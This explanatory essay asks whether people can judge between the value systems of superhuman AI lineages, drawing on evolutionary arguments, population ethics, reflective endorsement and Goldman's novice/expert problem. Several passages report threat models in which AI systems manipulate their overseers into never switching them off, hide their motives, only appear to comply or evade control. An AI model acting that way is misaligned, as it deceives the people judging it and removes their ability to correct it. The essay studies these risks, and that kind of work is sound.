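# Can people judge between the value systems of superhuman AI lineages?

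## Why might people have to choose between AI lineages?

An AI lineage is a line of AI systems in which each generation inherits design, training or values from the one before. OpenAI's GPT models form one lineage and Anthropic's Claude models another. Some people think it is safer to let several lineages with different values develop than to rely on one, since nobody knows which values are right. To give the best lineage more influence than the others later, someone would have to recognise it, and by then all of them may reason about ethics better than any person can. Finding out whether people could recognise it would take both moral philosophy and experiments.

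A value system is the set of things an agent treats as good or bad, and how it weighs them when it acts. Two agents may both value honesty and kindness but act differently when a true answer would hurt someone, because they weigh the two differently. A language model gets its value system mostly from the people who wrote its training texts, according to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). Those people disagree, so one model can give answers to different prompts that imply inconsistent values. Developers try to make the model's values more consistent by writing long documents that set out the values they intend and training the model towards them. Lawfare, a publication on law and security policy, calls these documents AI constitutions.

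Superhuman means more capable than the best people at a given task, here including moral reasoning and argument. A program that beats every chess player is superhuman at chess but may be no help with a moral question such as euthanasia.

Moral uncertainty is the state of not knowing which moral view is correct, or which one people would endorse after reflection. Philosophers often express it as credences, which are degrees of belief that add up to one. For example, a person might give 0.6 to a theory on which only consequences matter and 0.4 to one that forbids certain acts whatever their consequences. *Accounting for Context* (2026) describes how AI researchers also use credences to combine the values of different groups in a society. But a divided society differs from an unsure person, because its members may disagree while each feels certain.

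The judge is the person, group or institution that must decide which lineage's values are better, such as a company's board or a whole electorate. Governments have begun to take an interest in the role. Lawfare describes an expansive effort by the US federal government to dictate the values of widely used models through means including executive orders and procurement rules.

### Breeding and evolving

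AI models form lineages because developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on new data, and someone else may then fine-tune the result. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) represents these relationships as a tree, with a pretrained model at the root and exactly one parent for every other model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. One IBM model had 146 derivatives over five generations. The researchers compared traits such as licences, languages and tasks, which they took from each model's description. Models from one family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings were on average more alike than parent and child, because developers' changes came fast and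 ran in similar directions. These data show that lineages exist, but not whether values pass down them.

AI lineages may be subject to natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He expects AI systems to differ in goals and abilities, developers to reuse designs and data from one generation to the next, and firms to copy the systems that perform well.

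Hendrycks compares an agent whose rule is never to break the law with one whose rule is not to get caught breaking it. The less scrupulous agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and firms that want to keep up will adopt agents like it. Over many fast generations, the most influential systems will be selfish, by which he means that they spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Even if some developers succeed in building altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones, which he expects to outcompete them.

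If Hendrycks is right, letting the lineages compete is not a neutral way to find the best values. The economist Tyler Cowen soon objected, in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), that the argument leapt to extreme conclusions without a formal model. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich challenge the biology in *The Selfish Machine?*. They point out that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, since dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of puppies. Yet breeders have selected many breeds for meekness, and a dog that attacks people rarely gets to breed. In their view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness, but AI is being domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. Commercial competition need not change this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become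 safer because passengers want safety.

Boudry and Friederich add two qualifications. A domesticated system can still be dangerous if its breeders want it to be, as an army might. And Hendrycks's argument would apply to AI systems that went feral, meaning that they began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for resources. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who work on evolutionary biology and AI, think AI is moving towards open-ended evolution, and in *Evolvable AI* (2026) they want controls on replication. In his review, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry thinks that scenario is further off than they do.

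The domestication reply depends heavily on people being able to tell helpful AI systems from unhelpful ones, as a dog breeder can see which dogs bite. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built the sort of model Cowen had asked for. In it, AI systems either help people, which slows their own growth, or put all their resources into replication. Systems of one lineage share software and hardware and so tend to fail together, after which people restore some of them. If people restore mainly the helpful ones, helping insures a lineage against these failures, and a lineage that helps can outgrow one that does not. But if restoration is all that people can offer, and their accuracy in telling the two kinds apart is below a certain threshold, selection favours no helpfulness at all, even among systems that cannot recover without people. The model is abstract,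 and helping versus not helping is a far coarser distinction than one between two moral outlooks, but accuracy presumably matters at least as much when the distinction is finer.

### The diversity hedge

Investors who do not know which share will rise buy several. The diversity hedge carries this idea over to values:

1. Nobody knows which value system is right, and a single powerful lineage with the wrong one could do lasting damage.
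2. People should therefore keep several lineages with different value systems, so that not everything depends on one being right.
3. Later, when they know more, people should recognise the best lineage and give it more influence.

Some people openly advocate keeping several AI lineages. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* proposes that each leading laboratory write many constitutions instead of one and build different AIs on them. It argues that variety lowers risk, adds political legitimacy, produces value that a single system would not, and avoids value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes too entrenched to revise. Researchers at King's College London recommend what they call agentic neurodivergence, which *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) defines as competing AIs whose goals overlap partly or not at all. According to King's College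 London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), they gave models different roles, some putting human welfare first and others the environment, and tried to push them towards extreme positions. Commercial models resisted, which also made them harder to correct if they were already going wrong. Open-source models were easier to sway and produced a wider range of views. The researchers count that as resilience, but others could probably talk such models out of good positions as well as bad ones.

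The King's proposal stops before the third step. No system is ever meant to dominate, so nobody has to pick a winner. Researchers can then study the value of variety on its own, as Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* does with simple models.

Variety among AI lineages offers only limited protection. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a thousand AIs are no help if they all care about slightly different weird ends. Lineages may also differ less than one would expect from their number, because their makers train them on much the same human texts and, as Boudry and Friederich note, borrow freely from one another.

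Suppose, though, that the lineages really do vary, and that each of five has an independent one in five chance of holding values that deserve trust. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single lineage. But a judge who picks among the five at random still has only a 20 per cent chance of ending up with a trustworthy one, and a judge whom the worse lineages can charm has a lower chance than that. If the plan is to end with one lineage in the lead, any improvement in the odds has to come from the judge's ability to tell the lineages apart.

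The same assumption appears in proposals that do not mention hedging. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants people to pass most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values by reflection. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. They should also check that the AIs are good at philosophy, want moral truth, have coherent preferences that are open to change, and have handled smaller decisions well. One suggested test is to ask professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. These checks require competent human examiners, but Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions only once the AIs "display immense cognitive superiority", when humans are least able to examine them.

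### Should people choose at all?

Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, would rather people did not choose between AI lineages. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, he calls for people to let their artificial descendants choose what to become. He argues that evolution makes creatures wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards descendants, even strange ones. Human-level AIs do not yet live alongside people, so he thinks people should be indulgent towards them. They will carry no DNA, but he says culture long ago overtook DNA as the main thing people pass on, and developers are now passing on laughter, music, law and much else to AIs. He means "descendant" literally, and in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says a descendant is any similar future thing that one causes and that has a similar tendency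 to cause more. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* he criticises those who expect AIs to lose everything of value as training and selection change them, because their arguments would also condemn any descendants who changed, including human ones.

The last point is fair, since human values have changed a great deal and will keep changing. The rest of the argument is weaker. A reader commented on the Overcoming Bias post that Hanson had not shown why anyone should care about descendants in his sense, and that people's attachment to human children need not extend to machines. Natural selection may favour creatures that indulge whatever resembles them, but that does not establish what people ought to want. Hanson also ranks descendants himself, holding in the same post that the ones most worth indulging inherit more features, need more support, hurt other descendants least and seem likely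 to spread widely. Anyone who tried to follow that advice when choosing between several AI lineages would have to find out which does the least harm, and so would still have to judge between them.

Others want the future to stay governed by human values, or at least human interests. Yudkowsky and Soares write on their companion page that a world of diverse AIs will permanently include happy, free people only if some of those AIs specifically want such people around. That wish must still guide what the AIs and their successors do later, whatever assurances the AIs gave early on. Bentham's Bulldog has the reverse fear, that AIs will lock in the moral beliefs of people living now, including their mistakes. Both positions require someone to judge between AI lineages, though by very different standards.

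### Two tasks and five ways to fail

A judge has to find out what each lineage values and then rank those values, and it is easy to confuse the two tasks. Tests might establish beyond doubt that a lineage gives an animal's suffering the same weight as a person's, yet the judge could still have no idea whether this counts for or against the lineage. Another judge might be quite sure that honesty matters most but be unable to tell which of two plausible systems is honest.

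Ranking lineages can fail because there is no agreed standard. Bentham's Bulldog takes an example from population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds that contain different people. Totalists add up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theorists count an extra life as good only if its welfare passes some threshold, so they could consider the totalist's ideal world bad if it held enough lives below that threshold. Two careful judges with complete information could therefore favour different lineages.

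People could agree on a standard and still be unable to apply it. A superhuman lineage may base its case on an argument that no person can fully follow. People would then have to judge the lineage by something else, such as its record or what its rivals say about it.

One of the lineages may also have changed the judge's views before the judge decides. If it did so through manipulation, meaning methods that work whether or not the reasons are good, the verdict is worth little. Hendrycks expects selfish systems to persuade their overseers to delegate more to them and never switch them off. The judge may not notice the manipulation, because being persuaded by bad reasons can feel just like being persuaded by good ones.

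False information causes harm earlier, while the judge is still learning what the lineages value. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish system might hide its motives if it understood how people select, but they add that this assumes the system is already selfish, which is what needs explaining. Lo and Zhao get a similar result without assuming deliberate deceit. When evaluation is imperfect, strong penalties can favour lineages that only appear to comply, or that evade control, over lineages that comply.

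Even a correct judgment has no effect if people lack the power to enforce it. Hendrycks describes systems so enmeshed in power grids, finance and private life that people can no longer easily turn them off. In Lo and Zhao's model, even a lineage that people have successfully corrected reverts once restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding the behaviour they wanted. Lo and Zhao therefore urge people to set up effective evaluation and targeted rewards now, while people still strongly influence which systems spread.

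## What would make one value system better than another?

Someone choosing between AI lineages first has to decide what "better" means, unlike a dog breeder who is already selecting for meekness. Appealing to human values will not settle the question. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values do not define a single fixed target, so people can test whether a system is aligned only after they have specified one. Even "what people want" could mean their instructions, their preferences or their interests, and these can conflict. For example, giving a smoker the cigarette they ask for follows their instructions but goes against their interests.

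Arguments about which AI values would be best rely on three standards. One is reflective endorsement, or what people would approve of after learning more and thinking longer under good conditions. By this standard, a judge is wrong to pick a lineage that people would reject after such reflection, even if they like it now.

Another standard is moral truth. Moral realists, in the sense used here, believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, just as it is true that there is no largest prime number. If they are right, the better lineage is the one whose values are closer to the moral truth. Choosing the other would be a mistake even if every person and every lineage approved of it forever.

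A judge who cares instead about fairness among many views sets aside the question of which view is right. People have always disagreed about values and may never stop, so this judge prefers the lineage that gives each view reasonable influence. By this standard, it is a mistake to impose one view on everybody, even if that view is true.

The role of human judgment depends on the standard. If the standard is reflective endorsement, what people think partly settles the answer, because the reflection has to start from attitudes they actually have. If there is an independent moral truth, human opinions are only evidence about it and may be wrong. In engineering terms, according to *The Specification Trap* (2025), a moral realist has to estimate the right values for an AI rather than specify them. If the standard is fairness, people's views are like claims in a dispute. They can deserve weight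 even if they are incorrect, and the judge's own convictions are one claim among many.

### Two lineages and two worlds

Suppose a judge must choose between two lineages that differ only in their population ethics. The totalist lineage values *n* people at welfare *w* at *n* × *w*. The other holds a critical-level view with the level at 10, so it values the same people at *n* × (*w* − 10). A life at welfare 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The lineages can bring about one of two worlds.

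| | Lives | Welfare of each | Value on the total view | Value on the critical-level view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 million | 90 | 90 million | 80 million |
| World B | 100 million | 5 | 500 million | −500 million |

The totalist lineage would create B. The critical-level lineage would create A, and would rather have no people at all than B. Neither has made a factual error or wishes anyone harm, so the judge cannot choose between them by testing for honesty or competence. Their disagreement also depends on a single number, the critical level. If it were below about 4.1, both lineages would prefer B.

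A judge who relies on reflective endorsement would ask what people would say about A and B after long thought. A moral realist would insist that at least one lineage is wrong, whatever people would say. A judge concerned with fairness might favour A, because it is good under both views, while B is a disaster under one of them. Totalists could reply that this compromise gives up 410 million units of value by their measure, and that it lets anyone veto an option by calling it a disaster.

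*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses two rules that a judge could use when unable to decide between the two views. Under My Favorite Theory, the judge follows whichever theory seems most probable. Under meta-decision theory, the judge treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts and chooses the option with the highest expected value. Let *p* be the judge's credence in the total view and 1 − *p* the credence in the critical-level view. In millions, the expected value of A is then 90*p* + 80(1 − *p*), and that of B is 500*p* − 500(1 − *p*). B's is higher only if *p* is above about 0.59. A judge with a credence of 0.55 would therefore choose the totalist lineage under My Favorite Theory but its rival under meta-decision theory. The calculation assumes that a unit of value on one view equals a unit on the other, and Dale and Saad count such comparisons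 among the difficulties for meta-decision theory.

Population ethics affects how people judge history. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill note in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) that if the US fertility rate had never fallen below four, the country would now have more than a billion people. On the total view, the move to small families, which many people would call progress, has arguably prevented an enormous amount of welfare.

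### Where does reflection end?

The best-known version of reflective endorsement comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is actually in box B, so in an obvious sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better. He then extends the idea to everyone, proposing that a powerful AI work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they hope to be, and had done more of their growing up together. The AI should act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant this as a plan for a single AI, but a judge could also use it to compare lineages, by favouring the one that humanity would favour under those conditions.

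Yudkowsky named three ways the extrapolation could go badly. Spread is unpredictability in what someone would end up wanting. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a man would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. It ranges from results people would agree with as soon as they heard the explanation to results they would find incomprehensible.

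Yudkowsky trusted predictions about people's remote future selves more as warnings than as instructions. Suppose those future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can grasp. That would be a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill the world with them. A judge might apply the same rule by requiring weaker evidence from predicted reflection to reject a lineage than to promote one. In the same essay, however, Yudkowsky made his rules about influence optional because he feared they would make it too hard to improve on the first design.

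Reflection gives the judge an answer only if it leads to a definite conclusion. Suppose Anna and Ben start with the same opinions and hear the same two arguments in a different order. Anna first learns that the total view ranks B above A. She finds this repellent and adopts a critical-level view. When she later learns that her new view implies it is bad to create 100 million people whose lives are worth living, she accepts that. Ben hears about those 100 million people first, finds the critical-level view callous and becomes a totalist. When he learns that he must now prefer B to A, he accepts that. They end up with different views, though neither has made an error of fact or logic.

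Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so most people's agreement about health, wealth and freedom is weak evidence that they would agree at the end. Those goods also help with almost any goal. A person who cares only about pleasure and a person who cares only about satisfied preferences both want good hospitals, but with enough technology the first might choose a state of undifferentiated bliss that the second would hardly count as a life. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people will probably reflect with the help of different AI advisers. If so, the lineages would help shape the reflection that people use to judge them.

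Yudkowsky accepted that different starting rules might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standards. He did not much mind, as long as people ended up in what he called a nice place to live. Anna and Ben would disagree about whether B was such a place. The judge can't settle the disagreement by asking which method of reflection people would prefer, because preferences about methods are also values, and *The Specification Trap* points out that people disagree about those too.

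*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* calls extrapolated volition a weak basis for human survival, because nobody without superhuman intelligence can check whether the process converges or whether it has only one endpoint. *Positive Alignment* (2026) drops the assumption of a coherent endpoint and aims for the many goals that people actually pursue. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects to the idea that an idealised, hypothetical state of mind represents people's values more truly than the messy preferences they express.

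The philosopher Alex Horne keeps ideal selves but argues that a person's actual self is completely free to choose which one to obey. That seems reasonable when Anna is deciding how to live, and it would let her stop worrying about Ben's route. But a judge of AI lineages chooses for billions of people who might pick other ideal selves, and Anna's freedom to choose for herself doesn't give her the right to choose for them.

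### Horror and approval

The judge might try looking directly at the future each lineage would create, instead of predicting anyone's reflection. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome of the extrapolation and answer only yes or no. He was uneasy about the idea, and imagined showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Some would have been glad that slavery was gone, but even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. He was certain that something about a good future would horrify people today, so the Last Judge's horror would be poor evidence that anything had gone wrong.

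Hanson argues that such changes in values have come mostly through competition and accident rather than reasoning, and that they would continue without AI. People today are glad that the ancient Greeks did not lock in the values of later generations, so he concludes that perhaps they should not try to lock in the values of AIs.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), that being glad in this way is almost automatic, because nearly anyone who comes into existence with some set of values is glad that nothing steered the world towards different ones. If people accidentally created a future full of beings that wanted to maximise suffering, those beings would be glad too. A fairer test is whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad that they had not steered later values. One traditional answer is yes, because someone could have explained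 to Aristotle why slavery is wrong and persuaded him.

Hanson cannot easily accept that answer, since he denies that reasoning drove the change. If he is right about history, the Greeks might have hated modern values even after full reflection. Letting values drift would then mean accepting a future that people today would also hate on reflection. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how far apart the Greeks and modern people would remain. But he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what later minds care about, and his argument does not remove it.

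The answer matters for any plan to compare lineages after they have been running for a while, because people who grew up under one lineage's influence will probably approve of it, and so will the lineage itself. Their approval counts only if people with other starting points would come to share it after reflection. Even that requirement is controversial. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future has recognisably human values, with the hope for a "worthy successor" whose values differ radically from those of people today. People who hold the first view would reject a lineage for being alien, but those who hope for a worthy successor might count that in its favour.

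### If there is a moral truth

A moral realist can hope that superhuman lineages will discover moral truths that people have missed. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of coming to agree on them. It does not treat agreement as certain, because what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them are still open questions.

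An AI's discovery in ethics would be harder to confirm than one in a game. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) argues that an AI would have an ethics of its own only if it derived moral principles, intended to act on them and revised them when they conflicted. Lu compares such an AI to AlphaGo, which beat the best Go players with moves so original that professionals began to study them. But Go players knew those moves were good because they won games. There would be no such test for a new moral principle from an AI lineage, so people would have to compare it with their own moral intuitions.

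Evolutionary debunking arguments attack those intuitions. Dale and Saad introduce them with a story about a pill. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you find out that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. A debunking argument treats natural selection as the pill:

1. Natural selection has strongly shaped people's values.
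2. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, and does not track moral truth.
3. People's values are therefore unjustified, even if some of them happen to be correct.

Some versions target only a few values, such as egoism or the preference for one's own species. The most ambitious would discredit all human values and leave no path to better ones. Telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, would not help in that case, because choosing that instruction also relies on human values. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial, and they think the sweeping versions are arguably the least plausible. They worry that even an unsound argument may reasonably lower people's confidence, or change the values of an AI that accepts it.

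Suppose a lineage reports that debunking arguments have persuaded it to give up any special concern for human beings. It may have outgrown a prejudice or malfunctioned. A human judge will probably find the report alarming, but that alarm is the kind of reaction the arguments discredit. Asking other lineages may not help much either, because those that agree with people could have learned the same evolved belief from human texts.

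Dale and Saad recommend erring towards AIs that update too little in response to debunking arguments. A wrong response to such an argument could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a proper response would not by itself make a dangerous AI safe. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can outgrow many mistakes but must not adopt a goal that destroys the whole future. This is a good reason for a judge to be wary of lineages that change their values quickly, but such caution has a drawback if people's current values already cause great harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that factory farms slaughtered over 70 billion land animals in 2025, and a lineage that hesitated to question people's preference for their own species would be slow to object.

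Dale and Saad argue that giving up on independent moral truth does not reliably avoid the problem. Suppose moral facts are whatever people would settle on after reflecting with full information, and someone believes that wasting food is always wrong. If people would drop that belief on learning how it evolved, then its evolutionary history is evidence against it even on this view. The claim that morality depends on people's attitudes is also a claim about how things are, and evolution may have led people to get it wrong.

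*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* takes nearly the opposite position and uses evolved moral intuitions as the standard. If those intuitions define what is right, evolution cannot have led people away from the right values. The proposal works better for ruling lineages out than for choosing among the rest, because the intuitions order outcomes only partly. Killing everyone is clearly wrong by this standard, but the intuitions give little guidance on choices far removed from the conditions in which people evolved, presumably including the choice between a million lives and 100 million.

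### What would the ants want?

In the cases so far, the judge could understand the options, but that may not always be true. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had once aligned humans with their interests, and he writes short fictional memoirs by those humans. In one, people build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, because an ant can understand those services. They never study disease, and a plague wipes out colonies while they keep building. In another, people get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms to kill, which nobody could explain to an ant.

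In later memoirs, people have more freedom, but fixing one problem creates another. In one, people may act only in ways ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another, people must keep the anthill exactly as it is, and they eventually fill other planets with laboratories to protect it. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. After some controversy, it decides to send some ants off at close to the speed of light.

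The Council is trying to apply reflective endorsement, but Conitzer doubts that its question has a meaning. An ant that understood relativity would have to be so different from real ants that the Council might learn nothing about ants from its wishes. If the Council gave up on the question and maximised ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them. Similarly, when a superhuman lineage reports what people would endorse, it could in effect be reporting its own opinion.

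The analogy may exaggerate, because people have language, write down their values and argue about them, and can agree to be guided by an adviser they do not fully understand. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI might stay close enough to people that, with a lot of help, they can still weigh in usefully. He sees no good reason to be confident of this, and he cites quantum physics as something already near the limit of what people can grasp. People's endorsement is a weaker basis for judging between value systems when they understand less of them.

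If there are moral truths, the Council could aim at those rather than at the ants' imaginary wishes. Conitzer thinks that moral realists may therefore be more comfortable leaving matters to a superintelligent AI, which others have defended more fully. But he asks whether people would accept the result if it were right for humanity to die out slowly and be replaced by a society of lizards. Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise think that the correct moral view may be too alien to motivate anyone. A judge who would reject the lizard society no matter how strong the evidence that it was right is using some standard other than moral truth.

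### Fairness among many views

If nobody can establish which values are right, people may still agree on how to treat one another's values. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who says that fairness requires that he own the world. In response, he asks the reader, as a third party, what general rule the writer of a powerful AI should follow, and deletes the reader's own name from the advice. Even a selfish reader would then have no reason to side with Dennis. He also imagines cautious al-Qaeda programmers who ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in their position. They decide they would tell him to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, and conclude that they should do the same.

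*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) interprets the story as two sides discovering that they share a single extrapolated volition, a framing it does not find very useful. The story does not really require this. The programmers agree to the procedure because they expect everyone to accept Islam, and the atheist presumably expects something else. At least one side will be disappointed, and an agreement based on such expectations may not last once the result is known.

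*Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow human aspirations rather than human flaws, objects that extrapolated volition is "volitional all the way down". If idealised people would approve of some well-meant deception, an AI following their wishes would deceive. The paper proposes requiring accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, on the grounds that almost any goal depends on them, and allowing many different values beyond that. People can check much of this today, which is an advantage over predicting what idealised people would want. But the totalist and critical-level lineages could both meet every requirement and still disagree about A and B.

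Deciding what is fair also requires moral judgments, beginning with who counts. Dale and Saad note that people may be inclined to exclude digital minds only because of the kinds of cooperation available to their ancestors, and that ideas of fairness may have evolved because they helped groups cooperate. Debunking arguments can therefore apply to a fair procedure too.

Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when a large share of its members agree. They describe a toy version that someone could run as a test, but report no results. Three copies of the language model GPT-4 would play a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. The experimenters would give them invented evidence that the belief that premature death is bad has nothing to do with moral truth, then ask them to vote on killing a person in exchange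 for a slightly larger budget. The members would not know that the person is fictional. One vote against would be enough to block the killing.

If the totalist and critical-level lineages sat in such a parliament under a rule of unanimity, B could never pass. A might pass, since both prefer it to nothing, unless the totalist insisted on a larger population. The rule is meant to make mistakes of inaction more likely than mistakes of action, on the theory that people can correct mistakes of inaction later. That is sensible when waiting does little harm, but Conitzer's colonies died of a fungus that the humans were not allowed to treat. People would also have to choose the parliament's members, so they would need a way to tell an able defender of each outlook from a poor one.

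## Can a non-expert tell which of two moral experts is right?

In Plato's early dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether someone who knows no medicine could tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good reasons to trust one apparent expert over another when the two contradict each other and the novice cannot become an expert before choosing between them. A judge of superhuman AI lineages faces the same problem if the lineages understand ethics better than any person but still disagree, as the totalist and critical-level lineages do about worlds A and B.

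The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on experts is always blind. Goldman is more hopeful. He compares the novice to a juror who has heard two eyewitnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The juror can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman looks for similar checks on experts that a novice could carry out without having an opinion on the question in dispute.

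Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows many more truths about a subject than most people, or believes fewer falsehoods, and can use this knowledge to answer new questions. Ethics can have such experts only if some moral answers are correct, either because there are moral truths or because people would endorse those answers after reflection. Goldman also allows for a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and arguments thoroughly but may be wrong about the main questions. A superhuman lineage could easily be an expert in this weaker sense, and it might know every argument in population ethics but still have bad values.

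### Following an argument and watching one

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can. Some statements are esoteric because the novice does not know the technical terms, but many statements in ethics are esoteric even though the novice understands every word. Anyone can understand the claim that an extra person with a welfare of 5 makes the world worse, but it is much harder to find out whether the claim is true. A judge may therefore find a lineage's moral arguments much easier to read than a physics paper, and wrongly conclude that they are easier to check.

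A novice has direct justification for believing an argument's conclusion if they can see that the premises are true and support it. When the novice cannot check the premises, they may still get indirect justification by watching how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never rebuts any in return, the novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound. But Goldman thinks it reasonable to infer that the expert who gives them knows more, and so is more likely to be right. He puts much less weight on speed and smoothness, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also have.

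Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use even the rebuttals. He expects well-prepared debaters to look better than real experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters, because a layperson cannot tell a good rebuttal from one that only sounds good. Language models strengthen his point because they can produce a fluent reply to almost anything. Two superhuman lineages would presumably both have an answer to every objection, so the judge would see no difference between them. Watching them argue could still help if false claims are harder to defend than true ones, which experiments on AI debate try to establish.

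### A million copies

The novice can also ask what other experts think. Goldman uses probability theory to show that the number of experts who agree may be very weak evidence, even though most patients would take a recommendation from nine doctors out of ten as a good reason to have an operation.

Let H be the claim that world A is better than world B, and suppose the judge thinks H as likely as not. The judge consults an AI adviser, X, which would endorse H with probability 0.8 if H were true and 0.4 if H were false. X endorses H. By Bayes' theorem, the judge should multiply the odds on H by the ratio of those two probabilities, which is 2. The odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and the judge's credence in H rises from 0.5 to about 0.67.

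Now a second adviser, Y, endorses H as well. If "X" and "Y" stand for each adviser's endorsement of H, the ratio for both endorsements together is

[P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H)] ÷ [P(X | not-H) × P(Y | X and not-H)].

Y's agreement with X adds support for H only if Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when H is false. If Y agrees with X whatever X believes, both probabilities equal 1 and cancel out. Goldman compares such a Y to the slavish follower of a guru. The probabilities also cancel if Y is less slavish and would agree with X 70 per cent of the time whether or not H is true.

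| Second adviser | Chance of agreeing with X if H is true | Chance of agreeing with X if H is false | Combined ratio | Judge's credence in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, and as reliable as X | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Partly independent | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Agrees equally often either way | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Exact copy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |

Ten independent advisers as reliable as X would give a ratio of 1,024 and leave the judge almost certain, but a million exact copies of X would give a ratio of 2, the same as X alone.

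Copies of a model do not always agree, because models choose their words partly at random. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o to the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever would kill one person and save several others. GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever in 41.5 per cent of cases and no in 30.7 per cent, and otherwise avoided the question or refused to answer. If a million copies voted, yes would almost certainly beat no, and the judge would learn very precisely how GPT-4o tends to answer. After that, more votes would give the judge no further evidence about whether to pull the lever, because all the copies got that tendency from the same training.

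Near-unanimity among copies of a model is no better evidence that their answer is right. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, another OpenAI model, o1-mini, answered yes to the trolley problem 99.2 per cent of the time, which shows only that it had a stronger tendency to say yes than GPT-4o. The two models also differed over whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. GPT-4o never said yes, while o1-mini did so 40.1 per cent of the time. Since models from one company can disagree about ethics, they are not simply copies of each other, and agreement between them might be some evidence that they are right.

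Agreement between separate lineages should count for more than agreement within one, but probably not as much as agreement between people who formed their views independently. Goldman notes that two people in the same field have often learnt from the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other. AI lineages similarly learn from much the same human texts. Their agreement counts most when one would have caught the other's mistake, perhaps because its makers trained it towards quite different values.

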